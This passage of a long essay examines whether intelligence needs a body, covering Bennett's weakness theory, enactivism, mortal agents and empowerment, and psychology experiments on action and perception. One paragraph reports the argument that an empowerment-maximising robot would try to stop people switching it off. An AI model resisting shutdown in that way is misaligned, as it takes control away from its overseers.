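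Changing the vocabulary also changes which rules are simple. The rule "both bits 0" took two facts before and now takes one. If the vocabulary contained every possible fact (16 in this small world), a single fact could express any rule, so all rules would be equally simple. Bennett concludes that complexity has no objective meaning and that simplicity doesn't cause good predictions.

Bennett offers an explanation for why simple rules tend to predict well in practice. Real bodies have finite vocabularies, because physics limits how much information can fit in a bounded region. Engineers and natural selection favour bodies that can use a limited vocabulary for many purposes, so widely useful rules end up with short expressions. This is plausible, and it would explain why Occam's razor works for creatures like us even if the universe is not biased towards short programs.

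*Position* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) applies the argument to agents built around large language models. Such a model receives information about its surroundings as tokens, which are small units of text, and some of that information may be lost in the conversion. If a model in the warehouse relied on written reports that never mentioned whether a crate was stable, its policy could not depend on the crate's stability.

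The dualist framework can also represent this limit by counting the reports as part of the environment, as it does with sensors and limbs. Legg and Hutter treat the limit as a lack of information from the environment, whereas Bennett treats it as lower intelligence in the machine.

### Trying it on arithmetic

Bennett tested whether weak rules generalise better than short ones in binary addition and multiplication. Each operation has 16 possible four-bit inputs. Attaching the four-bit answers gives 16 strings of eight bits. A trial had four steps:

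1. The program deleted one bit, in the same position, from all 16 strings. The task was to restore it.
2. It drew a random sample of the complete strings to use as examples.
3. It found two logical formulas that fitted the examples, the weakest and the shortest.
4. It applied each formula to all 16 incomplete strings. A formula counted as generalising only if it reproduced the full set exactly.

Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size. The table shows how often each formula generalised.

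| Operation | Examples | Weakest | Shortest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% | 2.1 |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% | 5.0 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% | 2.2 |

The weakest formulas generalised at 110 to 500% of the shortest formulas' rate, which is an improvement of 10 to 400%, but two of Bennett's later papers describe it as an improvement of 110 to 500%. The lowest and highest figures are also the least certain. The lowest is for addition with six examples, where each rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is larger than the difference between them. The highest is for multiplication, where the rates were 5% and 1%, and 1% of at most 256 trials is two or three successes.

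The results with 14 examples are much firmer. The weakest formulas succeeded 68% of the time (±11 points) and the shortest 24% (±10). Even when they failed to restore everything, the weakest formulas got more of the strings right on average. According to the thesis, the advantage of weak rules is greatest when examples are scarce, but in the table the advantage grew with the number of examples.

The results in the table are decent evidence for a method of learning, but not against software minds. An ordinary program on an ordinary computer produced both kinds of formula, and the vocabulary stayed the same throughout. A dualist could accept all the results and build an agent that preferred weak hypotheses to short ones.

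### The best possible body

Bennett uses weakness to propose an upper limit on intelligence that is meant to be objective in a way that AIXI's is not. In the first stage of the proof, the vocabulary is fixed. The weakest correct policy is then the most likely to generalise, so no system with that body can do better than to adopt it. In the second stage, the vocabulary varies while the goal stays the same. Some bodies allow weaker correct policies than others, and the best possible system combines the best body with the weakest correct policy that body can express.

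In the two-bit world, the machine with four facts has a correct policy of weakness 3 for the first task. The machine that can express only "the state is 00" and the second bit has no correct policy with a weakness above 2. The four-fact machine is therefore better for this purpose, whatever software the other one runs.

The bound defines the best system but doesn't provide a way to build it, since that would require searching an enormous space of possible bodies. In that respect, it resembles Orseau and Ring's equation for the best first program. Bennett infers from this limit that artificial general intelligence will be safer but more limited than theorists have supposed.

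However, the proof is only as sound as its claim about AIXI, its way of counting tasks and its choice of vocabulary.

### Reference machines and hardware

Bennett's main evidence that software intelligence is subjective is Leike and Hutter's theorem that AIXI can perform arbitrarily badly with the wrong reference machine. In the 2022 paper, $f_2$ is the universal Turing machine "on which AIXI runs", and the physical body is part of $f_3$. In the 2025 survey, $f_2$ is the hardware. The thesis reverses the labels, so that the world is $f_1$ and the mind $f_3$, and uses both meanings of $f_2$ a few pages apart. Bennett first describes $f_2$ accurately as the machine that "decodes AIXI's guesses", but later uses it to mean the body.

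But a reference machine is only a convention for measuring the length of descriptions, not the hardware an agent runs on. Suppose a warehouse machine runs an approximation of AIXI that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter Python programs. Moving the approximation to a different make of chip that also runs Python correctly changes neither the weights nor the machine's choices. Rewriting it to measure lengths in LISP changes the weights, and may change the choices, even on the original chip.

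In Bennett's notation, the reference machine that sets AIXI's prior belongs inside $f_1$, not $f_2$, because it is part of the agent's specification. The one that sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure is not $f_2$ either; it concerns $f_3$, because it determines how much each possible world counts.

Legg and Hutter don't score $f_1$ either. The 2025 survey defines $f_2(f_1)$ as behaviour, and the policy that Legg and Hutter score is a complete description of behaviour. They could agree that a file of machine code has no intelligence until something runs it, and still measure the resulting behaviour without referring to the hardware. The thesis also misdescribes their measure as rating agents higher if a shorter program can describe their behaviour. The measure weights *environments* by simplicity and sets no limit on how complicated an agent's behaviour can be.

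The analogy partly holds, because a reference machine and a chip are both interpreters, and a string of bits means nothing without an interpreter. But this likeness doesn't give Bennett a physical reason why $f_2$ matters.

Orseau and Ring had already given an argument against disembodied histories. If a crate crushes the chip, $f_2$ changes halfway through the task, and there is no longer a single behaviour to score. Bennett calls their work "commendable and compelling" but objects that it keeps some symptoms of dualism. Their argument is stronger than Bennett's because it doesn't depend on a resemblance between two kinds of machine.

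### Counting tasks

Bennett's proof that weak policies generalise best assumes that all the tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely. If $L_{\mathfrak{v}}$ is the set of all statements, the 2023 paper gives the probability that a policy $\pi$ suits an unknown task as

$$p(\pi) = \frac{2^{|E_\pi|}}{2^{|L_{\mathfrak{v}}|}}$$

The two-bit world has nine statements, so "first bit 0" gets a probability of $2^3/2^9$, or 1/64, and "both bits 0" gets $2^1/2^9$, or 1/256. The empty statement, which rules nothing out, has all nine statements in its extension and gets a probability of 1. It should therefore suit every task, but it doesn't suit the one in the example, because it allows "first bit 1" as well as "first bit 0", and a correct policy must allow exactly the correct outputs.

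The formula counts the sets of outputs that a policy *allows*. Bennett's stricter definition gives a different count. For example, the new input "second bit 1" has three possible outputs, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible sets of correct outputs, if an input may have no correct output. "First bit 0" is correct for one of these sets. "Both bits 0" is also correct for one, the empty set, because it allows no output for this input. If every task is equally likely, the two policies are equally likely to generalise.

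More generally, once the inputs are fixed, every policy is correct for exactly one set of outputs, so a uniform distribution over tasks doesn't favour weak policies. One repair would be to require every input to have at least one correct output, which eliminates the only set that suits "both bits 0" and restores the expected result. But two policies that both allowed some output for every input would still tie, even if one was much weaker.

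Statements of the theory from 2026 start from a different assumption, roughly that the requirements a system hasn't met yet are interchangeable. If success means not ruling out any of those requirements, weak policies have the advantage. This definition of success fits many practical cases, such as keeping one's options open before a journey. It fits less well where a wrong answer has serious consequences, because a policy that allows everything never rules out a requirement but gives no guidance.

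Bennett defends the uniform distribution by arguing that the environment is impartial. It makes things exist or not exist and otherwise has no preferences, so a theory shouldn't favour some goals over others. This is a reason for the theory to be neutral, but it doesn't show that a machine meets all tasks equally often. Addition, for example, is one of a vast number of ways to pair four-bit inputs with four-bit answers, and people need it far more often than almost any of the others.

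Hibbard had found a similar problem in Legg and Hutter's setting, where equal weights could give every agent the same score. Bennett acknowledges that another rule for choosing may do better than weakness on "cherry-picked" tasks. But the tasks that a physical world presents to its inhabitants are always a small selection of the possible ones, whether or not anyone chose them.

### Choosing a vocabulary

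Bennett gives a good reason to distinguish a score's dependence on vocabulary from Leike and Hutter's problem. A theorist can choose any reference machine, but a body's vocabulary is physically determined. In the thesis, Bennett describes a maze robot that can sense walls and turn right but can't turn left. "Wall close, pivot left" isn't a statement in its vocabulary, and no redefinition would let it turn left.

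The answer works best when everyone agrees about what to describe. A laptop's vocabulary might consist of the voltages on its transistors, the bits in its memory or the letters on its screen. All three are real, but each gives a different set of statements and different weaknesses. Bennett's definition of an abstraction layer begins "We single out a subset", without specifying who chooses the subset. The vocabulary of the first warehouse machine could include its distant arm or stop at the walls of the server room. Orseau and Ring faced the same choice of boundary when they had to decide which bits were the agent.

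Weakness also depends on redundant facts. Suppose the first two-bit machine keeps its four facts and gains a fifth, "the state is 00". This fact is true in exactly the same state as the pair "first bit 0, second bit 0". But the single fact has a weakness of 4, because a statement containing it can also include either half of the pair, both, or neither. The pair has a weakness of 2, because a statement containing it can only include the new fact or leave it out.

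Bennett presents weakness as a measure of function, unlike length, which measures form. In this case, the weakness doubles even though only the form differs. The proof that all rules can be equally simple has the same gap, because it assumes that a statement has the same extension as a single fact true in the same states.

Facts irrelevant to the task also affect weakness. If the machine could also express the value of a third, irrelevant bit, the weakness of "first bit 0" would rise from 3 to 9. Comparing policies in one body may still be fair, since they would share the extra facts. The upper bound requires comparing different bodies, which is harder because a machine shouldn't count as more intelligent for being able to express irrelevant facts, such as the colour of its casing.

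One could avoid these problems by counting states instead of statements, so that a policy is weaker if it is true in more states. But Bennett deliberately assumes nothing about how many states there are, and there may be infinitely many. Under the theory, no one inside the world can know what the states are, either. Bennett grants that the results are "only meaningful if one accepts that our formalism is reflective of reality".

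### Granite and other bodies

Bennett counts a human, a machine and a slab of granite as bodies, because each constrains what can happen next. This is close to the weakest of the five meanings of embodiment, under which even chairs have bodies. The thesis reports that conference audiences often took the argument to be sentimental about biological bodies, or to claim that intelligence involves something no computer could do. Bennett rejects both readings. Some enactivists hold that cognition can't be computation, and Bennett disagrees with them as firmly as with those who locate the mind in software.

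Most enactivists require more of a body than this. *The Embodied Mind* began with living creatures, and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still holds that an autonomous system needs a body that "sustains and regulates itself" by interacting with its surroundings. Neither a server nor a piece of granite does this. Bennett's theory therefore supports the claim that intelligence is always physical, but not the claim that a chatbot lacks a body. It leaves open whether an intelligent system must be alive, have limbs or sustain itself.

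Bennett tries to explain where goals come from. Some things last as the world changes, and the thesis treats whatever lasts as what *ought* to exist. On this account, the more specific purposes of living things develop from this basic one. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects to theories of this sort in general. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but a thermostat's target temperature comes from its designer, while a cell's needs come from the cell itself. If lasting is enough to give something a purpose, the theory can't explain that difference.

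Bennett would have to reply that purposes come in degrees, since persistence is only the starting point. A rock has a tiny vocabulary (being here, falling), so it has few policies and almost nothing to adapt. A person has a huge vocabulary. This ranks rocks and people sensibly, but it doesn't show that the person's goals belong to the person in a way that a thermostat's goals don't belong to the thermostat.

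In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) distinguishes animals from computers more sharply, by how far down the Stack they hand over control. In an animal, both the cells and the whole organism adapt. In a typical AI system, only the top layer adapts during use, while the chip and most of the software beneath the model stay fixed. In the thesis, Bennett likens this arrangement to an inflexible bureaucracy and argues that adaptability at high levels depends on adaptability at lower ones.

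This claim is more interesting than the one about granite because it could be false. A fixed chip can run any program that fits in its memory, so rigid hardware doesn't in principle rule out many policies. It may make them run slowly or use a lot of energy, and Bennett counts energy efficiency as part of intelligence. Hardware can also be made less rigid. Engineers already make chips whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture, and Bennett names these as a step towards machines that adapt at lower levels.

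### Mortal and immortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described the separation of software from hardware more favorably, calling ordinary computation "immortal" because a program and everything it has learned can outlast the computer it runs on. In "mortal" computation, a system learns to use the quirks of its own hardware, so its knowledge is useless on any other device and is lost when that hardware fails. Hinton thought mortal computation might save a great deal of energy.

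Bennett replies that immortal computation doesn't exist. There are finitely many computers, and software is a state of one of them. When the hardware fails, the computation ends. Copying the program to another machine "births a new instance as mortal as the last".

Hinton's claim is about what a system knows, which can survive as long as one readable copy does, while Bennett's is about a particular run of a program, which ends when its machine stops. *big bots dont cry* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, takes a position opposed to Bennett's, that computation and even its execution are mathematical and lie outside any physical world. On that view, a program can't die, just as a number can't. But a mathematical object can't sort parcels, so a physical machine has to do it, and that machine needs electricity.

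If a crate crushes the chip on the warehouse machine's arm, the owner loses the chip, the current run and whatever the machine has learned since last night's backup. The owner can load the backup onto a new chip and have the arm working again by the afternoon. But if the machine had learned to exploit the peculiarities of its original chip, the backup might be useless on a new one, and a definition of the machine's intelligence would have to include that particular chip.

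## Whether intelligence requires a body that can be harmed

Many enactivists think cognition belongs only to systems that must act to keep existing. A mouse has to keep breathing, eating and repairing itself to exist, while a warehouse machine can be switched off for a weekend and still be the same machine on Monday. These enactivists think this difference matters more than whether a system has sensors or limbs.

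### Systems that make themselves

In the early 1970s Maturana and Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, or self-making, for what they took to be the minimal organisation of a living thing. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) uses a definition from Varela's later work, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that build and break down components. The components keep regenerating the network and mark it off from its surroundings as a single thing.

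The standard example is a cell. Its metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting away, so if one fails, the other does too. The cell is *precarious* because its parts tend to break down and it lasts only as long as it keeps replacing them. Varela later extended the idea to networks whose components aren't molecules, such as the nervous system, and called their organisation *autonomy*.

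The philosopher Hans Jonas compared an organism with a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo senses, moves and uses feedback to stay on course, but it exists whether it is running or at rest. Jonas wrote of the organism that "to be going is its very existence".

The contrast between living things and machines has exceptions. Fertility clinics store embryos in liquid nitrogen, where metabolism practically stops, and many develop normally after thawing. Few people would say that such an embryo had died and come back to life. But an embryo that isn't frozen must keep metabolizing to stay intact, while a switched-off machine can sit on a shelf for years.

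### From precariousness to meaning

A system either keeps making itself or it doesn't, so autopoiesis alone can't explain why one survivable situation would be better for it than another. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a second requirement, *adaptivity*, in 2005. Every living system can tolerate only a limited range of conditions. When an adaptive system is near the edge of that range, it can detect whether it is moving towards the edge or away from it, and can turn back if it is moving towards it. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) gives the classic example of a bacterium that swims towards chemicals it can metabolise and away from those that interfere with its metabolism.

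Evan Thompson and Di Paolo call this *sense-making*. Sugar has the same chemistry whether or not any bacteria are around, but it is food only for something that needs it. Combined with Jonas's point about machines, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A living system exists only as long as it keeps producing itself, under conditions that tend to break it down.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, whatever an observer thinks of them.
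3. So it has a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to carry on existing.
4. If it is also adaptive, it responds to events according to how they affect that goal, and so they have meaning for it.
5. Cognition is this kind of sense-making.
6. Present machines exist whatever they do, and their goals come from their designers. Nothing has meaning for them, so they have no cognition.

Froese and Ziemke turned the argument into two conditions for an enactive AI. The system must generate its own identity "at some level of description", and it must actively regulate its interactions with its environment to stay within the limits of its survival. They consider both conditions necessary for sense-making, but don't claim that they are enough for full agency. They call the first the "hard problem" of enactive AI because engineers can't meet it by building an agent directly, and would have to create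 surroundings in which an agent forms itself.

Giving a robot a variable called "hunger" doesn't meet the first condition. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer takes them to be about food and water. In another example, a robot has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on one half. A robot that crossed the middle would then fail, though nothing would have changed for it.

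The third step is the weakest, because a flame also lasts only under the right conditions but doesn't have the goal of staying alight. *Living systems* raises a similar objection from within the autopoietic tradition, arguing that the interaction between organisms and their environments doesn't justify the enactivists' talk of purposes. Froese and Ziemke admit that precariousness doesn't logically entail a meaningful perspective, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent the whole theory is. That is a reasonable request for a theory of life, but a weak basis for denying that a machine is intelligent.

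### Mortality in reinforcement learning

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, restate much of this position in the terms of reinforcement learning. They borrow two phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *Being-in-the-world* means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are all part of the environment's state. If $s$ is that state, one can write their account of a single step as

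$$o = \text{sense}_s(s), \qquad i \sim \pi_s(\,\cdot \mid o), \qquad a = \text{act}_s(i)$$

The sensors turn the state into an observation $o$, the policy turns the observation into an intention $i$, and the actuators turn the intention into an action $a$. The subscripts mean the state of the world can change how each part works. Dust on the lens affects the sensors, a worn joint affects the actuators, and an overheated chip affects the policy. The policy $\pi$ has no subscript in AIXI's framework, but Orseau and Ring's framework already let the environment change it.

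*Being-towards-death* adds mortality. A terminal state is one that no action can change, so the probability of moving from $s$ to $s$ is 1 whatever the agent does. Christov-Moore and colleagues explain that they mean the end of the agent's own capacity to act, recover or influence anything. Taken literally, the formal definition would require the whole world to stop changing, but a warehouse keeps running after a crate destroys one of its machines. An agent is *mortal* if it faces terminal states and nobody will reset it the way an experimenter resets a video game. Its *integrity* is its ability to avoid terminal states, and its *health* is its chance of keeping that ability over a given period.

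They argue that a mortal agent should keep its options open, and they measure options by *empowerment*. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, define it for an agent in a given state as

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; O)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $O$ is what it observes next, and $I(A;O)$ is how many bits of information the action provides about the observation. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A warehouse arm with eight commands and eight distinguishable results has an empowerment of 3 bits. This falls to 1 bit if a jammed joint leaves only two distinguishable results, and to 0 if a crate crushes the arm's chip.

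Christov-Moore and colleagues claim that agents of this kind will generalise better. An agent that has to preserve its options for a long time as conditions change can't rely on responses suited to one task. It needs a model of causes and effects that includes its own body and still works in new situations. It should also become wary of actions that are hard to undo, such as smashing a glass jar instead of unscrewing its lid. Hutter complained in 2020 that researchers had little theory about irreversible mistakes, so this part of the proposal fills a gap.

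The other claim is that such agents can come to care for others. Other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, so keeping them in good condition is often worthwhile. An agent that is unsure of its own boundaries may also come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiments of their own and give no figures for those they cite. In one cited experiment, agents that used the state of a simulated body to switch between policies did better than standard agents, and their advantage grew in more complex environments. In another, each of two agents had to keep its internal state stable to survive. The agents helped a partner only when its distress counted directly in their own drives, not when they could merely observe its state. This result weakens the argument as much as it supports it, because mortality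 and a shared danger didn't produce care until the experimenters added it.

An agent also doesn't have to be mortal to benefit from keeping its options open. Empowerment depends only on actions and observations, so a program in no danger could maximise it. Guckelsberger and Salge say that maximising empowerment can help an agent maintain a precarious existence but doesn't make its existence precarious. They also point out that a robot built to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that self-preservation carries this risk, but they suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

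### Internal embodiment

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) want to give language models something like the body's internal regulation. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* distinguishes *external embodiment*, interaction with a physical or virtual world, from *internal embodiment*, continuous tracking of one's own internal state. The journal *Neuron* published their article on 1 April 2026 (McNulty, 2026, *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*).

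Language models already have some external embodiment. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of robot bodies, including a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. But if the robot broke a leg, the model would be undamaged, just as the warehouse machine's program, running in another country, would be undamaged if the machine broke. Kadambi and colleagues argue that models also need internal variables that change over time and influence what they do. These needn't imitate biology. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* lists uncertainty, processing load and confidence as candidates.

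Kadambi and colleagues propose three groups of tests:

- *Homeostatic tasks.* The model has simulated energy and temperature, which fluctuate. It has to keep them stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interferes with the task it is supposed to be doing.
- *Prosocial tasks.* Several agents share an environment, and one agent's internal state affects another's. The tester sees whether they help or share resources when one is in distress.
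- *Self-monitoring.* The tester looks for signs that a model can track its own internal state. Playing a role doesn't count, and neither does criticising an earlier answer, since the model can simply read the answer. One possible method gets a model to describe its own internal representations in words.

The homeostatic tasks would be useful for showing whether a model can balance competing demands. But a model could pass by following an instruction to keep a number called "energy" above 20, and Froese and Ziemke would see no difference between that number and the robot's "hunger" input. Legg and Hutter could also accept the tasks unchanged, because a computable environment can include an energy level for the agent to manage. Processing load is a more promising variable because it is a real condition of the machine.

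As evidence that lacking a body limits AI models, Kadambi and colleagues use *point-light displays*, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human figure. Gemini 2.0 mistook one display for a constellation. Two later versions recognised the figure, but all three models tested in October 2025 failed when the image was turned by 20 degrees. UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, yet it also reports that newborns, who have never walked, can recognise these figures. The Gemini models also improved without gaining bodies. The lack of a body is therefore not a very convincing explanation for the models' failures.

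### Whether a simulated death would count

Christov-Moore and colleagues accept simulations as a way to study mortality. They suggest making a simulated camera blur as energy runs low, letting joints wear out, and allowing damage to the policy itself. A strict enactivist would not accept the result as a living mind. Froese and Ziemke treat a terminal state that a modeller has written into a program as an external constraint.

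Being mortal in the 2025 sense is therefore a weaker requirement than being precarious, because a chip under a crate can be destroyed but doesn't have to make itself. Needing food doesn't make a robot precarious either. EcoBot-II, a robot from the 2000s, ran on electricity from microbes that digested unrefined biomass. Froese and Ziemke agreed with its makers that this was a symbiosis between the robot and the microbes, since the robot didn't produce itself.

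The simulated cell that Ikegami and Suzuki built on a grid is a harder case. It makes and repairs its own membrane from the particles around it. The membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from the supply of particles, so the cell moves towards places where they are more plentiful, although nobody programmed it to look for food. Froese and Ziemke accept this as a minimal model of a system whose goals are its own, but they report that enactivists disagree about whether such a model could itself be an autonomous system.

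The computer maintains every square of the grid, whatever the cell does, but this doesn't settle whether the simulated cell produces itself, since the laws of physics also maintain every atom of a real cell. The operator's ability to pause the simulation doesn't settle it either, since a clinic can pause an embryo by freezing it. If self-production is a pattern of organisation, as Varela's wider notion of autonomy suggests, it is hard to see why the pattern couldn't occur in a computer. If it requires real matter and energy, the enactivist needs to explain what matter and energy add.

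Kiverstein and colleagues accept that robots that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build, so they propose looking for self-sustaining patterns of *behaviour* instead. A habit, for example, lasts only if it is repeated. In their view, a network of such habits could give a robot norms and goals of its own without a metabolism. This is a considerable concession, because such a robot might never be in danger of dying.

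### Survival as one goal among many

Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing and unfamiliar world. In their view, living things need intelligence because this goal is hard, not because they have bodies. A digital agent would also need intelligence if its goal and digital environment were sufficiently complex. They add that a program that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively.

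This argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from the history of life that only living things can be intelligent. It also explains why precariousness doesn't guarantee much intelligence, since bacteria survive very well by simple means. But it doesn't answer the claim that an assigned goal isn't the system's own. Enactivists argue that a living thing has a stake in the outcome, and making a task harder doesn't give a system such a stake.

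Enactivists have to say that a goal is a system's own if the system's existence depends on pursuing it. They can't appeal to where the goal came from, because natural selection gave animals their hunger, and parents, teachers and employers give people many of their aims. Yet hunger strikers pursue a cause at the expense of their bodies, and the cause is surely theirs. Kiverstein and colleagues allow for this by saying that an organism's norms go beyond staying alive, but then survival no longer explains which goals are its own.

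Weinbaum and Veitas argue that intelligence begins before any problem is solved, with forming or identifying the problem. An agent that only ever solved problems set by others would lack something important. But one broad instruction can require an agent to identify many other problems itself. Ma and Narayanan imagine a person telling a language model to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model then has to set itself dozens of further problems, such as deciding what to sell, finding customers and noticing which methods pay best.

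Most of the enactive argument is about caring, and some is about consciousness. Froese and Ziemke ask whether a robot cares what it is doing and whether there is anything it is like to be one. Those questions matter a great deal for how people should treat a machine, but they have less to do with how well it performs. A surgeon who stopped caring about patients but operated exactly as before would be a worse person without being any less skilled. An enactivist can insist that "intelligence" should include caring, but then a bacterium would have some intelligence and a program that could do the surgeon's job might have none. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that the limitation they describe might not matter to an engineer.

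Caring could still affect performance if machines that don't care were bad at telling what is relevant, as Dreyfus feared. Froese and Ziemke suggest that a system with its own needs never has to sort through meaningless facts, because it perceives the world in terms of those needs. Such a system should cope better with surprises, and if it did, it would score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

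In one of Di Paolo's experiments, simulated robots evolved to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within set limits. If a neuron became too active or too quiet, its connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. At first the robots moved away from the light, which pushed their neurons outside the limits. The connections kept changing until the activity settled, and some of the robots began to approach the light again, although they had not evolved with swapped sensors. Keeping an internal state stable had helped them adapt. But Di Paolo set the limits, and a robot that failed to stay within them was in no danger of ceasing to exist.

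## What people and language models show about thought and the body

If thinking depends on the body, people with unusual bodies should think differently, and a system with no body should be incapable of some kinds of thinking. Psychologists have tested the first prediction by timing people's movements as they read or hear sentences, and by studying people born without arms or sight. Researchers can now use language models to test the second.

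### Sentences and arm movements

According to many embodied theories of language, people understand a sentence partly by simulating what it describes. On this view, someone who reads "Art handed you the pen" uses some of the same brain processes as someone taking hold of a pen.

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported what looked like direct evidence for this. People judged whether sentences made sense and answered "yes" by moving a hand either towards their body or away from it. Some sentences described movement towards the reader and others described movement away, such as "You handed Art the pen". People responded faster when their own movement matched the one in the sentence. In one experiment with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9% of a response time of about 1.8 seconds. Psychologists called it the *action–sentence compatibility effect*, and it became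 standard evidence for embodied theories of language.

Other laboratories had mixed success in repeating it. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger attempt, which Glenberg and Kaschak joined. Eighteen laboratories tested 1,492 people and kept the data of 1,278. Of these, 903 came from the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers.

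Each participant sat at a keyboard turned sideways, so that one answer key was close to the body and another was further away. The participant held down a key in the middle and listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they let go and pressed the near or the far key, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was the time until they let go. Before collecting data, the researchers decided that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter and that one over 100 would agree with the earlier studies. The native speakers' average times, in milliseconds, were:

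| | Answer towards the body | Answer away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average is 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions match. The uncertainty is only about 12 milliseconds either way, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

Morey and colleagues tested only one version of the experiment, and they note that other evidence remains, including brain scans that show activity in motor areas while people process language. But a scan can't easily show whether that activity produces the understanding or follows from it.

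The failed replication weakens the case for conceptualization, the thesis that a creature's body shapes its concepts. It barely affects the case for constitution, the claim that the body is part of the thinking system. Even a successful replication would have supported only conceptualization, because a change in response times doesn't show that the body is part of the thinking system. Something outside a process can also speed it up.

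### Recognising actions without arms

A better test of whether people need motor simulation is to study those who can't do it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if a task depends on sensory and motor experience, people who have never had that experience should do measurably worse at it.

According to some theories, people recognise an action by covertly imitating it. If so, people born without arms should struggle to recognise what others do with their hands, because they have never moved an arm and their motor cortex doesn't seem to represent the missing limbs.

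People mostly don't need to be able to make a movement to understand it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. Despite some variability, these people could perceive, predict, understand and remember arm movements as efficiently as anyone else. They also had a common illusion, in which people tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position unless the position ahead would be awkward for a human joint. Psychologists had taken this illusion as a sign that the viewer was simulating the movement, but these participants couldn't simulate it.

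Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) qualified their earlier conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*. They added three people to five from the earlier study and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs.

In the first test, participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar. Each clip came in 14 versions, and participants watched all 14 in order, starting with one that lasted a third of a second. The people born without arms needed a median of 4.3 versions to name the action correctly, compared with 4.7 for the comparison group, so they did at least as well.

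Participants then watched 40 point-light displays, each made of 12 dots. Half showed actions that viewers could identify only from the arms, and the other half showed actions such as walking backwards. The seven participants born without arms but with legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 others, compared with 14 and 17 for the comparison group. An eighth participant, born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds. When an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, the people born without arms recognised nearly all of them.

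People don't need arms to recognise arm movements, but having arms seems to help when the picture is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that covertly copying a puzzling movement helps a viewer keep it in mind for longer, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves. This gives some support to Kadambi and colleagues, who attributed AI models' misreading of point-light displays to the lack of a body. The support is limited because people who had never moved an arm still recognised half of the arm actions from a few dots.

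Vannuscorps and Caramazza think it less likely that people born without arms have developed unusually good vision to compensate, partly because some people who lose motor abilities as adults also continue to recognise actions normally. One patient, J.R., had a disease that progressively damaged the brain's motor regions. Over three years, J.R. had increasing difficulty performing actions but recognised them as quickly and accurately as before. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis are also good at reading expressions they have never made.

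These results count against a strong form of conceptualization, in which a person's concept of playing the guitar has to come from having hands. They also fit the functionalist expectation that one process can take over another's role. But they can't show that thinking needs no body at all, because every participant had a body and had spent their life watching people with arms.

### What blind people know about appearance

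John Locke thought that no explanation could make a person born blind understand colour. He supposed that such a person might learn to say, correctly, that marigolds are yellow while believing that "yellow" was a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much people can learn about what animals look like without seeing them. Twenty adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The table shows how closely the two groups' piles agreed, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and how consistently sighted people used the same words to describe their piles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

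| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew least about colour, although it is the easiest of the three to put into words. If they learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that bats are flying mammals can infer that they have fur and are shaped rather like birds, but can't infer that flamingos are pink from knowing what kind of animal they are.

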